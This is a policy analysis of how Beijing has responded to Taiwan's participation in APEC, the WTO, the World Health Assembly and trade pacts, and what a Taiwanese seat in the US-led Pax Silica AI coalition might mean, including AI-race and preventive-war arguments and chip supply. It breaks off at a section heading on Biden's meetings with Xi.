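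## How has Beijing reacted when Taiwan joined economic and technical bodies?

Taiwan joined the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in 1991 and the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2002, both with Beijing's agreement. These bodies resemble an AI coalition much more than a Speaker's visit does, because they deal in trade and technical rules and nobody expects their members to fight for each other. But Beijing cares a great deal about the terms on which Taiwan takes part. When it has not agreed to those terms, it has responded with anything from a spokesperson's complaint to a trade blockade of a European country.

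### Seats that Beijing agreed to

China, Hong Kong and Taiwan joined APEC together in November 1991, after South Korea negotiated a memorandum with each of them. APEC calls its members "economies", so nobody had to decide whether Taiwan was a state. Taiwan joined as "Chinese Taipei". By Beijing's account, the memorandum also bars Taiwan's foreign minister and deputy foreign minister from meetings. Taiwan's president does not attend the annual leaders' summit, an arrangement called the "Seattle model" after the host city of the first summit in 1993, as 星島日報's *深圳APEC* (2026) explains.

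The WTO admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy, so Taiwan did not need to be a state to join. Beijing insisted that China join before Taiwan, and the members of the WTO's predecessor accepted this in 1992. China joined on 11 December 2001, and Taiwan followed 21 days later as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu".

Taiwan cannot join Pax Silica alongside Beijing or just after it, because Beijing is not going to join a coalition meant partly to reduce dependence on China. Forethought's plan for an international AI project is closer to the earlier pattern, since Beijing and Taipei could both buy shares later.

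Membership of APEC did not end the arguments. China has hosted the leaders' summit three times, and 洪 (2026), in *洪浦釗觀點》中國APEC穿小鞋 台灣會員事實不變*, a Taiwanese opinion column, recalls how the invitation arrived each time:

| Summit | Taiwan's president | How Beijing sent the invitation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2001 | Chen Shui-bian, Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) | An unsigned fax | Beijing refused Taiwan's envoy, and Taiwan stayed away |
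| Beijing, 2014 | Ma Ying-jeou, Kuomintang | A deputy director of its Taiwan Affairs Office delivered it in person | Taiwan's envoy attended |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Lai Ching-te, DPP | An email | Taiwan's envoy attended |

Beijing was more courteous when Ma governed Taiwan than under Chen or Lai. Ma accepted the "1992 Consensus", a formula under which both sides say there is one China, while Chen and Lai did not. But Beijing still turned Ma down when he wanted to attend the 2014 APEC summit and meet Xi Jinping there.

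Taiwan's foreign minister protested about the 2026 email but said Taiwan would not give up its right to attend (謝, *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議*, 2026). The Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles the Chinese government's relations with the island, replied that Taiwan could come if it followed the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practice (Global Times, *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle*, 2026). Lai said Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis" with every other member (AsiaOne, *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'*, 2026). Taiwan attended even though the two governments described its participation in incompatible ways.

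Taiwan and China held 17 rounds of talks about APEC, starting from China's 2024 bid to host the meeting, a member of the delegation told 三立新聞網 (*新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例*, 2026). Taiwan wanted equal treatment and guarantees that its people would be safe in China. This is a surprising amount of contact, since Beijing refuses to talk to Lai, whom it calls a separatist. The talks also resemble those envisaged in Article 7 of the Anti-Secession Law, in which the two sides negotiate Taiwan's international role between themselves.

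The delegation also complained that Beijing had obstructed ministers' attendance. Yet Taiwan's labour minister had gone to an APEC ministerial meeting in Nanjing in September, according to *APEC邀請函涉矮化 洪申翰拿電郵：部長會議與領袖峰會性質不同* (李, 2026). Ministerial rank alone evidently does not disqualify an attendee, though it may become a problem around a leaders' summit.

Lai sent Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer. Taiwan usually picks executives or former officials to avoid this kind of trouble. Artificial intelligence was on the summit's agenda, and Shih called Taiwan an "indispensable partner" in the field, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026). Taiwanese scholars thought the visit went smoothly, although one observed that even handshakes with other leaders had been hard to arrange. Beijing can evidently tolerate Taiwan discussing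 AI alongside other governments when Beijing hosts and sets the terms.

### A seat that Taiwan lost

The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), is the best test of whether Taiwan can rely on Beijing's consent. From 2009 to 2016 Taiwan attended as an observer called "Chinese Taipei", at the invitation of the WHO's director-general, who sent a new one each spring. The arrangement began under President Ma Ying-jeou, and the last invitation went out shortly before Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP took office in May 2016.

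Beijing's stated reason for opposing Taiwan's attendance at the World Health Assembly is that Taiwan's new president did not accept the 1992 Consensus. The body, the name and the subject had not changed. In May 2026, after the assembly rejected, for the tenth year in a row, a proposal to invite Taiwan, China's Foreign Ministry blamed the DPP's "separatist stance" for removing the political basis for attendance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal*, 2026). The ministry also asserted that Taiwan has no right to take part without Beijing's approval. It cited Resolution 2758, by which the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the PRC in 1971, though the resolution does not mention Taiwan.

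Beijing allows some Taiwanese participation in technical work. Over the previous year, it approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO technical activities on subjects such as vaccine development and digital health. That is a small number for an island of 23 million, but the approvals suggest that Beijing objects less to Taiwanese experts taking part than to Taiwan holding a seat without Beijing's authorisation.

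Under the DPP presidents who have governed since 2016, Taiwan has lost its place at the World Health Assembly but kept its seats in APEC and the WTO. This is probably because Taiwan is a full member of APEC and the WTO, whereas it needed a new invitation to the assembly every year. Taiwan has so far attended Pax Silica as a guest. Washington issues the invitations, so Beijing cannot block them by itself. A future American president could quietly stop inviting Taiwan, but its participation would be harder to undo if it became a signatory.

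Full membership does not completely protect Taiwan from exclusion either. In March 2026 Taiwan withdrew from a WTO ministerial conference in Cameroon because the host's travel documents called it "Taiwan, Province of China". Bonnie Glaser, introducing *Next-Generation Perspectives on Taiwan* (Feinberg, Ferren and colleagues, 2026), calls this the first time Taiwan had been shut out of a forum where it is a full member, though the 2001 APEC summit looks like an earlier case. In both cases, Taiwan formally chose to stay away after the host had made attendance very hard to accept.

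Beijing defended Cameroon, and a foreign ministry spokesman called the one-China principle the "political premise" for Taiwan's participation in the WTO, according to China Daily's *Beijing* (2026). But Taiwan did not join on that basis. WTO rules require a separate customs territory to have full autonomy over its external trade, and do not require it to accept any view of sovereignty.

Glaser lists other cases from 2026 in which Beijing worked through a third government. Zambia, reportedly under pressure over its debts to China, moved to keep Taiwanese civil society groups out of RightsCon, a digital rights conference, and the organisers cancelled the event. Madagascar, Mauritius and the Seychelles withdrew permission for Lai's aircraft to cross their airspace. An AI coalition would avoid this problem if it held its summits only in the United States, as Pax Silica has so far. If the summits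 rotated among members, Beijing could press each host.

### Trade pacts without Beijing

In 2013 Beijing let Taiwan sign trade agreements with New Zealand and Singapore, neither of which recognises Taiwan as a state. Taiwan signed under its WTO name, at a time when Ma Ying-jeou was president and relations with Beijing were good.

Beijing was much less tolerant in September 2021, when Taiwan used the same name to apply to the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific Rim countries that does not include the United States. China had applied six days earlier. The day after Taiwan applied, China's foreign ministry opposed its entry into any official agreement or organisation, and 24 Chinese military aircraft flew into Taiwan's air defence identization zone, compared with an average of fewer than three a day that year.

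The flights look like a response to the application, but the National Day surge began only a week later, so Beijing might have sent many aircraft in late September anyway.

Beijing could keep Taiwan out of the CPTPP with little need to send aircraft, because new members need the agreement of all the existing ones, most of which trade heavily with China. By the end of 2025 the members had opened talks with Costa Rica and Uruguay but not with China or Taiwan, which had both applied earlier. If every member has a veto, a large outside power's opposition can work without a public threat.

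The closest precedent for Taiwan's position in Pax Silica came in 2022. That May, President Biden launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a group for economic cooperation, without Taiwan. Nine days later, Washington and Taipei announced a bilateral trade initiative instead. The two sides' unofficial offices signed its first agreement in June 2023, which covered customs procedures, regulation and small businesses but did not cut tariffs.

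Beijing told Washington to stop negotiating agreements with Taiwan that implied sovereignty or had an official character. It did not hold a large exercise after the signing. The next one came almost a year later, after Lai's inauguration. The August 2022 announcement of formal talks is less informative because it came just after Pelosi's visit, when Chinese aircraft were active for other reasons.

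### What Lithuania paid for a name

Most of Taiwan's unofficial offices across Europe use "Taipei" in their names. In July 2021 Taiwan announced that its new office in Lithuania would be called the "Taiwanese Representative Office". Beijing regards "Taipei" as the name of a city, but thinks "Taiwanese" suggests a separate country.

Beijing recalled its ambassador to Lithuania in August. The office opened on 18 November, and three days later Beijing downgraded diplomatic relations. In early December, Lithuanian exporters found that their country had disappeared from China's customs system, so they could not clear goods. The listing returned within days, but the obstruction continued. Chinese officials denied ordering a boycott.

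The European Commission, citing Chinese customs data, put the fall in Lithuania's exports to China at 80% for the first ten months of 2022. China had been buying only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so the direct loss came to roughly

0.8 × 1% = 0.8% of all exports.

Beijing also applied a more worrying, indirect form of pressure by pushing multinational companies, including the German car-parts maker Continental, to stop using Lithuanian components. This gave German business a reason to want Lithuania to back down. Taiwan offered a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit to reduce the economic damage. The European Union brought a WTO case in 2022, suspended it in January 2024 and let it lapse a year later.

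Lithuania had already angered Beijing before the dispute over the office's name. In May 2021 it left China's forum for Central and Eastern European countries, and its parliament described China's treatment of the Uyghurs as genocide. Beijing may have wanted to make an example of a government that was already annoying it. Still, Lithuania's president said in January 2022 that the mistake was the office's name, not the decision to open it.

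Many members of an AI coalition would have far more to lose. Australia, which signed both Pax Silica declarations, sends about a third of its goods exports to China, and an 80% cut in those sales would eliminate more than a quarter of its total goods exports. But China needs much of what Australia sells. When Beijing punished Australia in 2020, it restricted barley, wine, coal and lobster but not iron ore, much as it spared Taiwan's chips in 2022. China's need for such goods partly protects large suppliers, so the most exposed member would be a small one whose goods China could easily buy elsewhere.

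How a coalition admits members would therefore affect how easily Beijing could pressure them. If admission required a vote, Beijing could threaten each government over its vote, whereas if Washington alone decided, the other members could plausibly tell Beijing that they had no say.

### What Beijing has said about Pax Silica

Chinese spokespeople have objected to Taiwan's inclusion in American technology coalitions and, separately, to the coalitions themselves.

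| Date | Occasion | Who responded | Complaint about Taiwan | Complaint about the coalition or US policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | First Pax Silica summit, which Taiwan attended | Taiwan Affairs Office | Washington gave separatists a stage | A "democratic supply chain" defies market principles |
| 21 January 2026 | US–Taiwan trade deal | Taiwan Affairs Office | Taipei is paying for support for independence | Washington is draining Taiwan's industry |
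| 19 August 2026 | Draft US letter telling countries to choose sides | Foreign ministry | None | Countries should choose their own partners |
| 10 September 2026 | US cargo-tracking project in Panama | Foreign ministry | None | "Exclusive groupings" hold back development |
| 4 November 2026 | Taiwan considers tighter chip export controls | Taiwan Affairs Office | Taipei follows Washington at its own industry's expense | Containing China will fail |
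| 16 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, which Taiwan did not sign | Foreign ministry | None | AI should not have "exclusive groupings" |

The December reply is the most direct evidence of how Beijing sees Taiwan's presence. Peng Qing'en, a spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office, first addressed the platform that Washington had given Taiwan. He then accused Lai's government of selling off Taiwan's best industries in exchange for foreign support, in the Taiwan Security Monitor's translation. He warned that this would intensify tensions in the strait, and CGTN (2025) also reported the warning in English. He was answering a reporter's question and announced no countermeasures. Justice Mission-2025 began five days later, but the American arms package explains it better than Taiwan's presence does.

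Peng mostly argued that the arrangement was bad for Taiwan. He made the same argument in January about the trade deal, which he called a "selling-oneself contract". According to the Taiwan Security Monitor, he said its $500 billion amounted to a political donation of NT$680,000 from every person in Taiwan. The arithmetic is right, but calling the sum a donation is misleading because it consists of company investment and credit. Such figures are presumably aimed at Taiwanese voters.

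Six days after those remarks, Taiwan and the United States signed their joint statement on Pax Silica's principles. Beijing did not stage an exercise in response, but that is only one case, and the statement was bilateral, like the 2023 trade agreement.

The complaints of China's foreign ministry would apply to Pax Silica whether or not Taiwan belonged. In August a spokesman said that every country had the right to choose partners that suited its needs, according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). His colleague's September remarks, in Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026), were about Latin America. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to the November declaration by calling AI a "shared asset of humanity" before moving to another topic, according to the ministry's *Foreign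 Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026).

Xi's upcoming meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen does not seem to explain Beijing's mild reaction in November, because the same spokesperson, Mao, had attacked the G7 over Taiwan just four days earlier. The foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, had issued a statement supporting Taiwan's "meaningful participation in international organizations". Mao accused them of grossly interfering in China's internal affairs and of smearing China, according to Global Times' *China urges G7 to 'put its own house in order'* (2026).

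This comparison is only suggestive, because the G7 ministers had also criticised Chinese activity in the waters east of Taiwan. The mild November reply also cannot show how Beijing would react if Taiwan signed, because Taiwan had not done so.

Beijing also objects to the substance of joint technology rules. The November complaint in Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026) was about export controls that Taiwan was considering on its own. Taipei would face the same criticism for tightening those controls even if it stayed out of Pax Silica.

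### What separates the mild reactions from the harsh ones

| Case | Did Beijing agree? | Name used | US-led? | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEC, 1991 | Yes | Chinese Taipei | No | Joined at the same time; later fought over protocol |
| WTO, 2002 | Yes | Separate Customs Territory | No | Insisted on entering first |
| Health assembly, 2009–2016 | Yes | Chinese Taipei | No | Accepted an observer |
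| Health assembly since 2017 | No | Chinese Taipei or Taiwan | No | Blocked invitations |
| CPTPP application, 2021 | No | Separate Customs Territory | No | Objected; 24 aircraft the next day |
| Lithuanian office, 2021 | No | Taiwanese | No | Blocked Lithuania's trade |
| US–Taiwan trade initiative, 2022–2023 | No | Taiwan | Yes | Objected |
| Pax Silica summit, 2025 | No | Taiwan | Yes | Objected |

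With the rank of officials and the amount of security content included, there are five possible explanations for eight cases. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so the eight cases in the table are too few to show how much each feature matters. Pairs of cases that differ in only one important respect are more useful.

The clearest comparison is Taiwan's access to the World Health Assembly before and after 2016, which suggests that Taiwan's participation depends on Beijing's consent. The 2013 trade agreements and the CPTPP application also support this, although the CPTPP is more valuable and China wanted to join before Taiwan. Beijing consents when the government in Taipei accepts some version of one China, so it is very unlikely to do so under Lai. A Kuomintang president elected in 2028 might have a better chance, but China's foreign ministry would still object to "exclusive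 groupings".

Taiwan seems to need a careful name to avoid conflict with Beijing, but a careful name is not enough. Lithuania's experience shows that one provocative word can bring retaliation, yet neutral names did not protect Taiwan's CPTPP application or its place at the World Health Assembly. If Taiwan signed the Pax Silica Declaration as a "separate customs territory", Beijing would have one fewer grievance but would probably still complain.

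Beijing is strictest about Taiwan's president. It has never accepted one at an APEC summit, even when it was on good terms with him, but it received a Taiwanese labour minister in Nanjing during one of the worst periods in relations. Low rank does not guarantee acceptance, since the people Zambia moved to keep out of RightsCon were not officials.

In these cases, Beijing responded only with words to the two American-led arrangements, though American leadership might be expected to anger it more. Its harshest economic punishment fell on a country of fewer than three million people acting alone. Beijing may simply punish where it has little to lose, which would be some comfort to Washington but little to the smaller members of its coalition.

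The effect of a body's security role on Beijing's reaction is the hardest to judge, because APEC, the WTO and the World Health Assembly have almost no such role. Beijing could accept Taiwan in those bodies partly because nothing they did made the island harder to conquer or China weaker. Pax Silica's stated purposes include protecting sensitive technology, and Beijing believes the coalition exists to contain China, so its past reactions may be a poor guide to how it would treat Taiwan's membership in the coalition.

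## Does AI give Beijing a stronger reason to object than trade does?

China's economy and Taiwan's could both grow under World Trade Organization rules. But if an allied AI project gave its members a lasting military lead, that lead would weaken China's position relative to theirs.

The Pax Silica texts are about supply chains, but American politicians often describe AI as a contest with one winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2024 proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). A Chinese planner might well take such statements more seriously than the mild wording of a declaration.

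### Acting before the lead is secure

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position later. The best-known application of this logic to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The paper predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" rather than wait for the outcome. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

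IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three premises: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence; it therefore sabotages the American effort, or threatens to; and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. If the United States did not back down, the same reasoning would lead to war instead of a standoff.

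In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman use this to argue against racing at all. Anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should expect rivals to see that too, and to use coercion or force before the advantage exists. An allied project would face the same problem, because a monopoly shared among ten governments would still exclude China, although Belfield thinks the allies would reassure Beijing by restraining Washington.

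A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what Beijing would have to believe. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to a decisive American-led lead, and *L* its loss if that happens. Let *e* be the fraction of that danger that an attack on Taiwan would remove, by cutting off chips. Let *c* be the cost of the war to Beijing, after subtracting whatever it gains from taking the island. An attack pays if

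*e* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 100.

| Stage | *p* | *e* | Danger removed | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive lead looks unlikely; nearly all the chips come from Taiwan | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | No |
| A decisive lead looks likely; most of the chips still come from Taiwan | 0.4 | 0.4 | 160 | Yes |
| A decisive lead looks likely; many of the chips come from elsewhere | 0.4 | 0.15 | 60 | No |

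The dangerous period is in the middle, when Beijing already fears American AI and that AI still depends on Taiwan. Starting from the values in the top row, an allied project that raised *p* to 0.25 would make an attack worthwhile for Beijing, whether or not Taiwan had a seat. If Taiwan's seat alone raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.11, the danger an attack would remove would rise only from 50 to 55.

The military balance could easily matter more than either AI or trade. If Beijing grew confident of a quick victory and *c* fell to 40, an attack would leave Beijing better off in every row of the table.

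### From sabotage to Taiwan

Sabotage of an AI project could start with spying and cyberattacks and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, go as far as physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes the destruction of chip supply chains, which Taiwan is part of, among the more extreme steps.

Taiwan is also the essential part of the supply chain that Beijing could most easily attack without automatically attacking the United States or a treaty ally. American data centres are mostly on American soil. Of the five places that Belfield considers essential to the chip supply, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. If Beijing attacked Taiwan, it could hope that the United States would stay out.

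*Superintelligence Strategy* treats Taiwan as a weak point for the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an invasion could reverse the West's lead in AI chips, since China has its own, less advanced factories. They want the United States to make more of its chips at home. In their account, the danger comes from where the factories are, which Taiwan's membership in a coalition would not change.

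Several critics doubt that Beijing would go so far. Rendall and colleagues point out that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They do not rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

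Scholars also disagree about whether AI could deliver a decisive lead. It would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, perhaps by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power more widely. In it, political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could preserve a country's ability to retaliate, even against a superintelligence. If Beijing agrees with him, *L* is much smaller and the case for a preventive war mostly disappears.

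Cutting off chips also works slowly. Data centres would keep running on the chips they already have, so losing Taiwan would mainly limit how fast American computing could grow. Rendall and colleagues think preventive action would be most tempting if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. By then, an attack on Taiwan's factories might come too late. Beijing would gain the most by attacking years earlier, when the evidence of an American breakthrough was weakest and the war hardest to justify. This seems to be the biggest practical problem with applying the preventive argument to Taiwan.

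MAIM may not be stable enough to restrain anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it works only if the important officials already believe in it, and there are always some who don't. They expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. But they also think that racing without it would raise the risk of escalation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war. An allied project that followed this advice would need to offer China something, such as the shares in Forethought's plan.

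### What the exercises and models tested

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that make preventive war over AGI more or less likely. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A Chinese attack on Taiwan to hold back American AI would be of the second, less likely kind.

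*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the nearest thing to a war game on the subject, a series of exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI, and those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response. If Chinese officials reason similarly, their beliefs about AI matter more than Taiwan's formal status. But the participants were recommending American policy, so this is only indirect evidence about Beijing.

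Neither study isolates the role of chips. Researchers could do so by running two versions of the same Taiwan war game, one with nearly all the advanced chip factories on the island and one with half of them abroad, and comparing how often the Chinese team attacked. A third version could keep the factories on the island and give Taiwan a seat in an AI coalition. No published game appears to have done this, so claims about how much the chips affect Beijing's decision are based on argument.

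### How Beijing describes closed AI blocs

Chinese leaders have mostly complained about monopoly and exclusion. At a summit in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that no single country should monopolise AI and that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). On 16 July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed a year earlier. A month later, it had 38 members.

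In a position paper released on 23 July and submitted to a United Nations meeting, China said that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and that each has the right to choose its own path in developing AI. On that principle, Beijing can hardly deny that Japan or India may join Pax Silica, but it can still object to Taiwan's joining because it does not accept that Taiwan is a country with such a right. This objection is much like the one Beijing makes in trade bodies, and its published doctrine on AI gives it a weaker objection to the coalition itself.

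None of this language describes a closed AI bloc as a military alliance that China must break up. Public statements may not reveal what Chinese leaders privately fear, and a government planning a preventive war would not announce it. But China's behaviour gives some support to the milder reading. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

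Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, thought that Beijing might be betting that talk of AGI was overblown, and that it seemed to be concentrating on practical uses such as robotics. They warned that progress in American laboratories, export controls and heated rhetoric could make Chinese leaders reconsider. AI has advanced a great deal since the paper appeared in August 2025.

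### A shield and a target

The silicon shield combines two mechanisms. China would hurt its own economy by attacking a major chip supplier, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend one. The Stimson Center relies on the second mechanism when it argues that closer work on AI would reinforce the shield.

American export controls have weakened China's interest in keeping Taiwan's chip factories running. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explain that the controls increasingly cut China off from the leading-edge chips that TSMC makes for American companies. If Beijing cannot buy those chips anyway, it loses less by stopping their production, and doing so also denies them to the United States. The factories could then give Beijing a reason to attack, although China still buys other chips from Taiwan and would suffer from losing those.

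China's AI industry would benefit mainly because American companies would lose their supply of chips too, so Beijing would not have to capture the factories in working order to gain. Even if it did, it might not be able to run them, because the Dutch company ASML would presumably stop supporting its machines there.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think AI gives Beijing another incentive to act, but they expect its decision to depend mostly on political considerations rather than chips, because the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on eventually taking Taiwan. They also list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy and doubts about whether the PLA is ready after a series of corruption scandals.

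China can also put pressure on the chip industry without force. Chinese companies supply nearly all of the world's germanium and gallium, which chip-makers need, and Stimson Center research found that Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. In 2025 Beijing restricted rare earth metals in response to American technology controls. These measures are much more serious than banning citrus fruit. If Beijing wanted to punish an AI coalition specifically, it would seem more likely to start by withholding minerals than by invading, though withholding minerals would push members to find other suppliers.

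Americans who fear entrapment see the silicon shield as a liability. Goldstein (2026) warns of this in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. More chip factories in the United States would reduce that risk.

### Where the chips are made

TSMC's site near Phoenix, Arizona, is the main attempt to reduce reliance on Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The chip analyst Handel Jones, whose figures for the New York Times appear in SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), estimates that Arizona produces about 30,000 wafers a month. A wafer is the disc from which a factory cuts chips. TSMC makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan, so Arizona accounts for

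30,000 ÷ (30,000 + 250,000) ≈ 11%

of the combined total, or 9% using the higher figure for Taiwan. Jones himself puts it at 10% to 12% of TSMC's global supply. Arizona is also behind in quality. Smaller numbers of nanometres (nm) mark newer generations of chip:

| When | Arizona | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | One factory, making 4 nm chips | 2 nm and 3 nm chips |
| By the third quarter of 2027 | A second factory, making 3 nm chips | 1.6 nm chips expected |
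| No firm date for completion | 12 facilities, including packaging plants | 16 factories planned |

In January 2026 TSMC moved up the start of mass production at the second factory from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported. But Taiwanese rules require the company's overseas factories to stay at least one generation behind those at home, according to SETN. The gap is therefore partly the result of policy, and an AI coalition could ask Taipei to narrow it.

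Chips from Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the stage that joins separate pieces of silicon into a working processor. Until the United States has enough packaging plants, a blockade would therefore hold up much of the Arizona output too. At least two of the 12 planned facilities will package chips, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026).

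Reported totals for TSMC's US investment conflict. In July, the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) put the company's total commitment at $265 billion. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December, Trump gave the total as $365 billion, and Deutscher reported a new $100 billion. TSMC said the total was still $265 billion, according to The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). The extra $100 billion is probably the July increase counted twice.

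Taiwan does not expect to lose its dominance in chipmaking. When Trump claimed that the United States could take half the world chip market, Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that no matter how many factories the Americans build, "it won't be that many", according to *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (ANI, 2026). Even if the United States met its target of making 40% of the advanced chips it needs, it would still have to import the other 60%.

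Moving chip factories out of Taiwan makes the United States less dependent on the island, so Beijing might think American intervention less likely, but it also makes an attack less useful for slowing American AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected no meaningful American independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and they worried that Beijing might see the years until then as a shrinking window. Announcing the moves could add to that pressure, because Beijing can use the announcements to estimate when the window will close.

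The United States would still have an interest in Taiwan without the chips, since Washington supported the island long before TSMC existed. But a president who justified Taiwan's place in an AI project mainly by its factories would be relying on American dependence on those factories, which the government was spending heavily to end.

### What would a seat add?

TSMC already makes most of Nvidia's most powerful processors in Taiwan, and American laboratories train their AI models on them. If Beijing is worried about a decisive American lead in AI, the threat comes from this supply of chips, which would continue even if Taiwan never joined the coalition.

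The Taiwanese government openly says that American AI depends on Taiwan. In November 2026, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung published an article in *Foreign Affairs* titled "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan". Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that Lin called Taiwan "indispensable" and placed it on the same team as the United States. The State Department responded by praising trade and TSMC's investment. The department's website now lists 25 signatories to the Pax Silica Declaration and classes Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant". Chinese intelligence would learn nothing new about where the chips come from if that label changed.

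If Taiwan only signed a declaration, Beijing would have little reason to object beyond its familiar one about Taiwan's status. Joint rules on supply would give it another reason. At present, Beijing can hope that a friendlier government in Taipei will loosen Taiwan's export controls after the 2028 election. If Taiwan had bound itself to a common policy with a dozen other governments, its next president would find it harder to loosen them. Beijing would lose one of its peaceful ways of weakening American AI, which might make using force slightly more attractive.

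Sharing the project's AI with Taiwan would be the largest change. If Taiwan's armed forces could use the members' most advanced models to find targets, direct drones or defend networks, the island might become harder to conquer. Beijing would then have reason to object much more strongly than it does to Taiwan having a seat in a trade body, and perhaps to act before the systems were in use. The project could reduce this danger by giving Taiwan a share of the profits and a vote on supply rules while excluding military uses from the agreement, though Beijing would have to believe the limit was real.

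## How much ambiguity is left, and does it keep the peace?

Strategic ambiguity is still official American policy in December 2026, but the last two presidents have leaned in opposite directions on defending Taiwan. Joe Biden said four times that the United States would defend the island. Donald Trump has questioned whether American forces should travel 9,500 miles for a war, and is holding back a $14 billion arms package. These remarks have probably changed Beijing's estimate of American intentions more than Taiwan's signature on a supply-chain declaration would.

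### Four pledges and four corrections

| Date | Occasion | What Biden said | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | ABC interview | Named Taiwan beside NATO members, Japan and South Korea as places where the US would respond to an attack | An official said policy had not changed |
| October 2021 | CNN town hall | Yes, "we have a commitment to do that" | The White House said he was not announcing a change |
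| May 2022 | Press conference in Tokyo | Yes, when a reporter asked if he would get involved militarily | The White House, then Biden himself, said policy had not changed |
| September 2022 | CBS interview | Yes, US forces would defend Taiwan against "an unprecedented attack" | The White House said policy had not changed |

Biden repeatedly referred to a commitment to defend Taiwan, but neither the Taiwan Relations Act nor any treaty in force contained one. In the CBS interview he also said that Taiwan makes its own judgements about independence and that the United States was not encouraging it. His pledge strengthened the threat to Beijing and this remark loosened the restraint on Taipei, so both halves of dual deterrence shifted in Taiwan's favour.

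The corrections restored the official position, but Beijing could hardly ignore Biden's answers, because the president, not his press office, would give the order to fight. He gave much the same answer repeatedly over 13 months, so it was unlikely to have been a slip. But the pledge was personal and lapsed when he left office in January 2025.

### Three meetings with Xi

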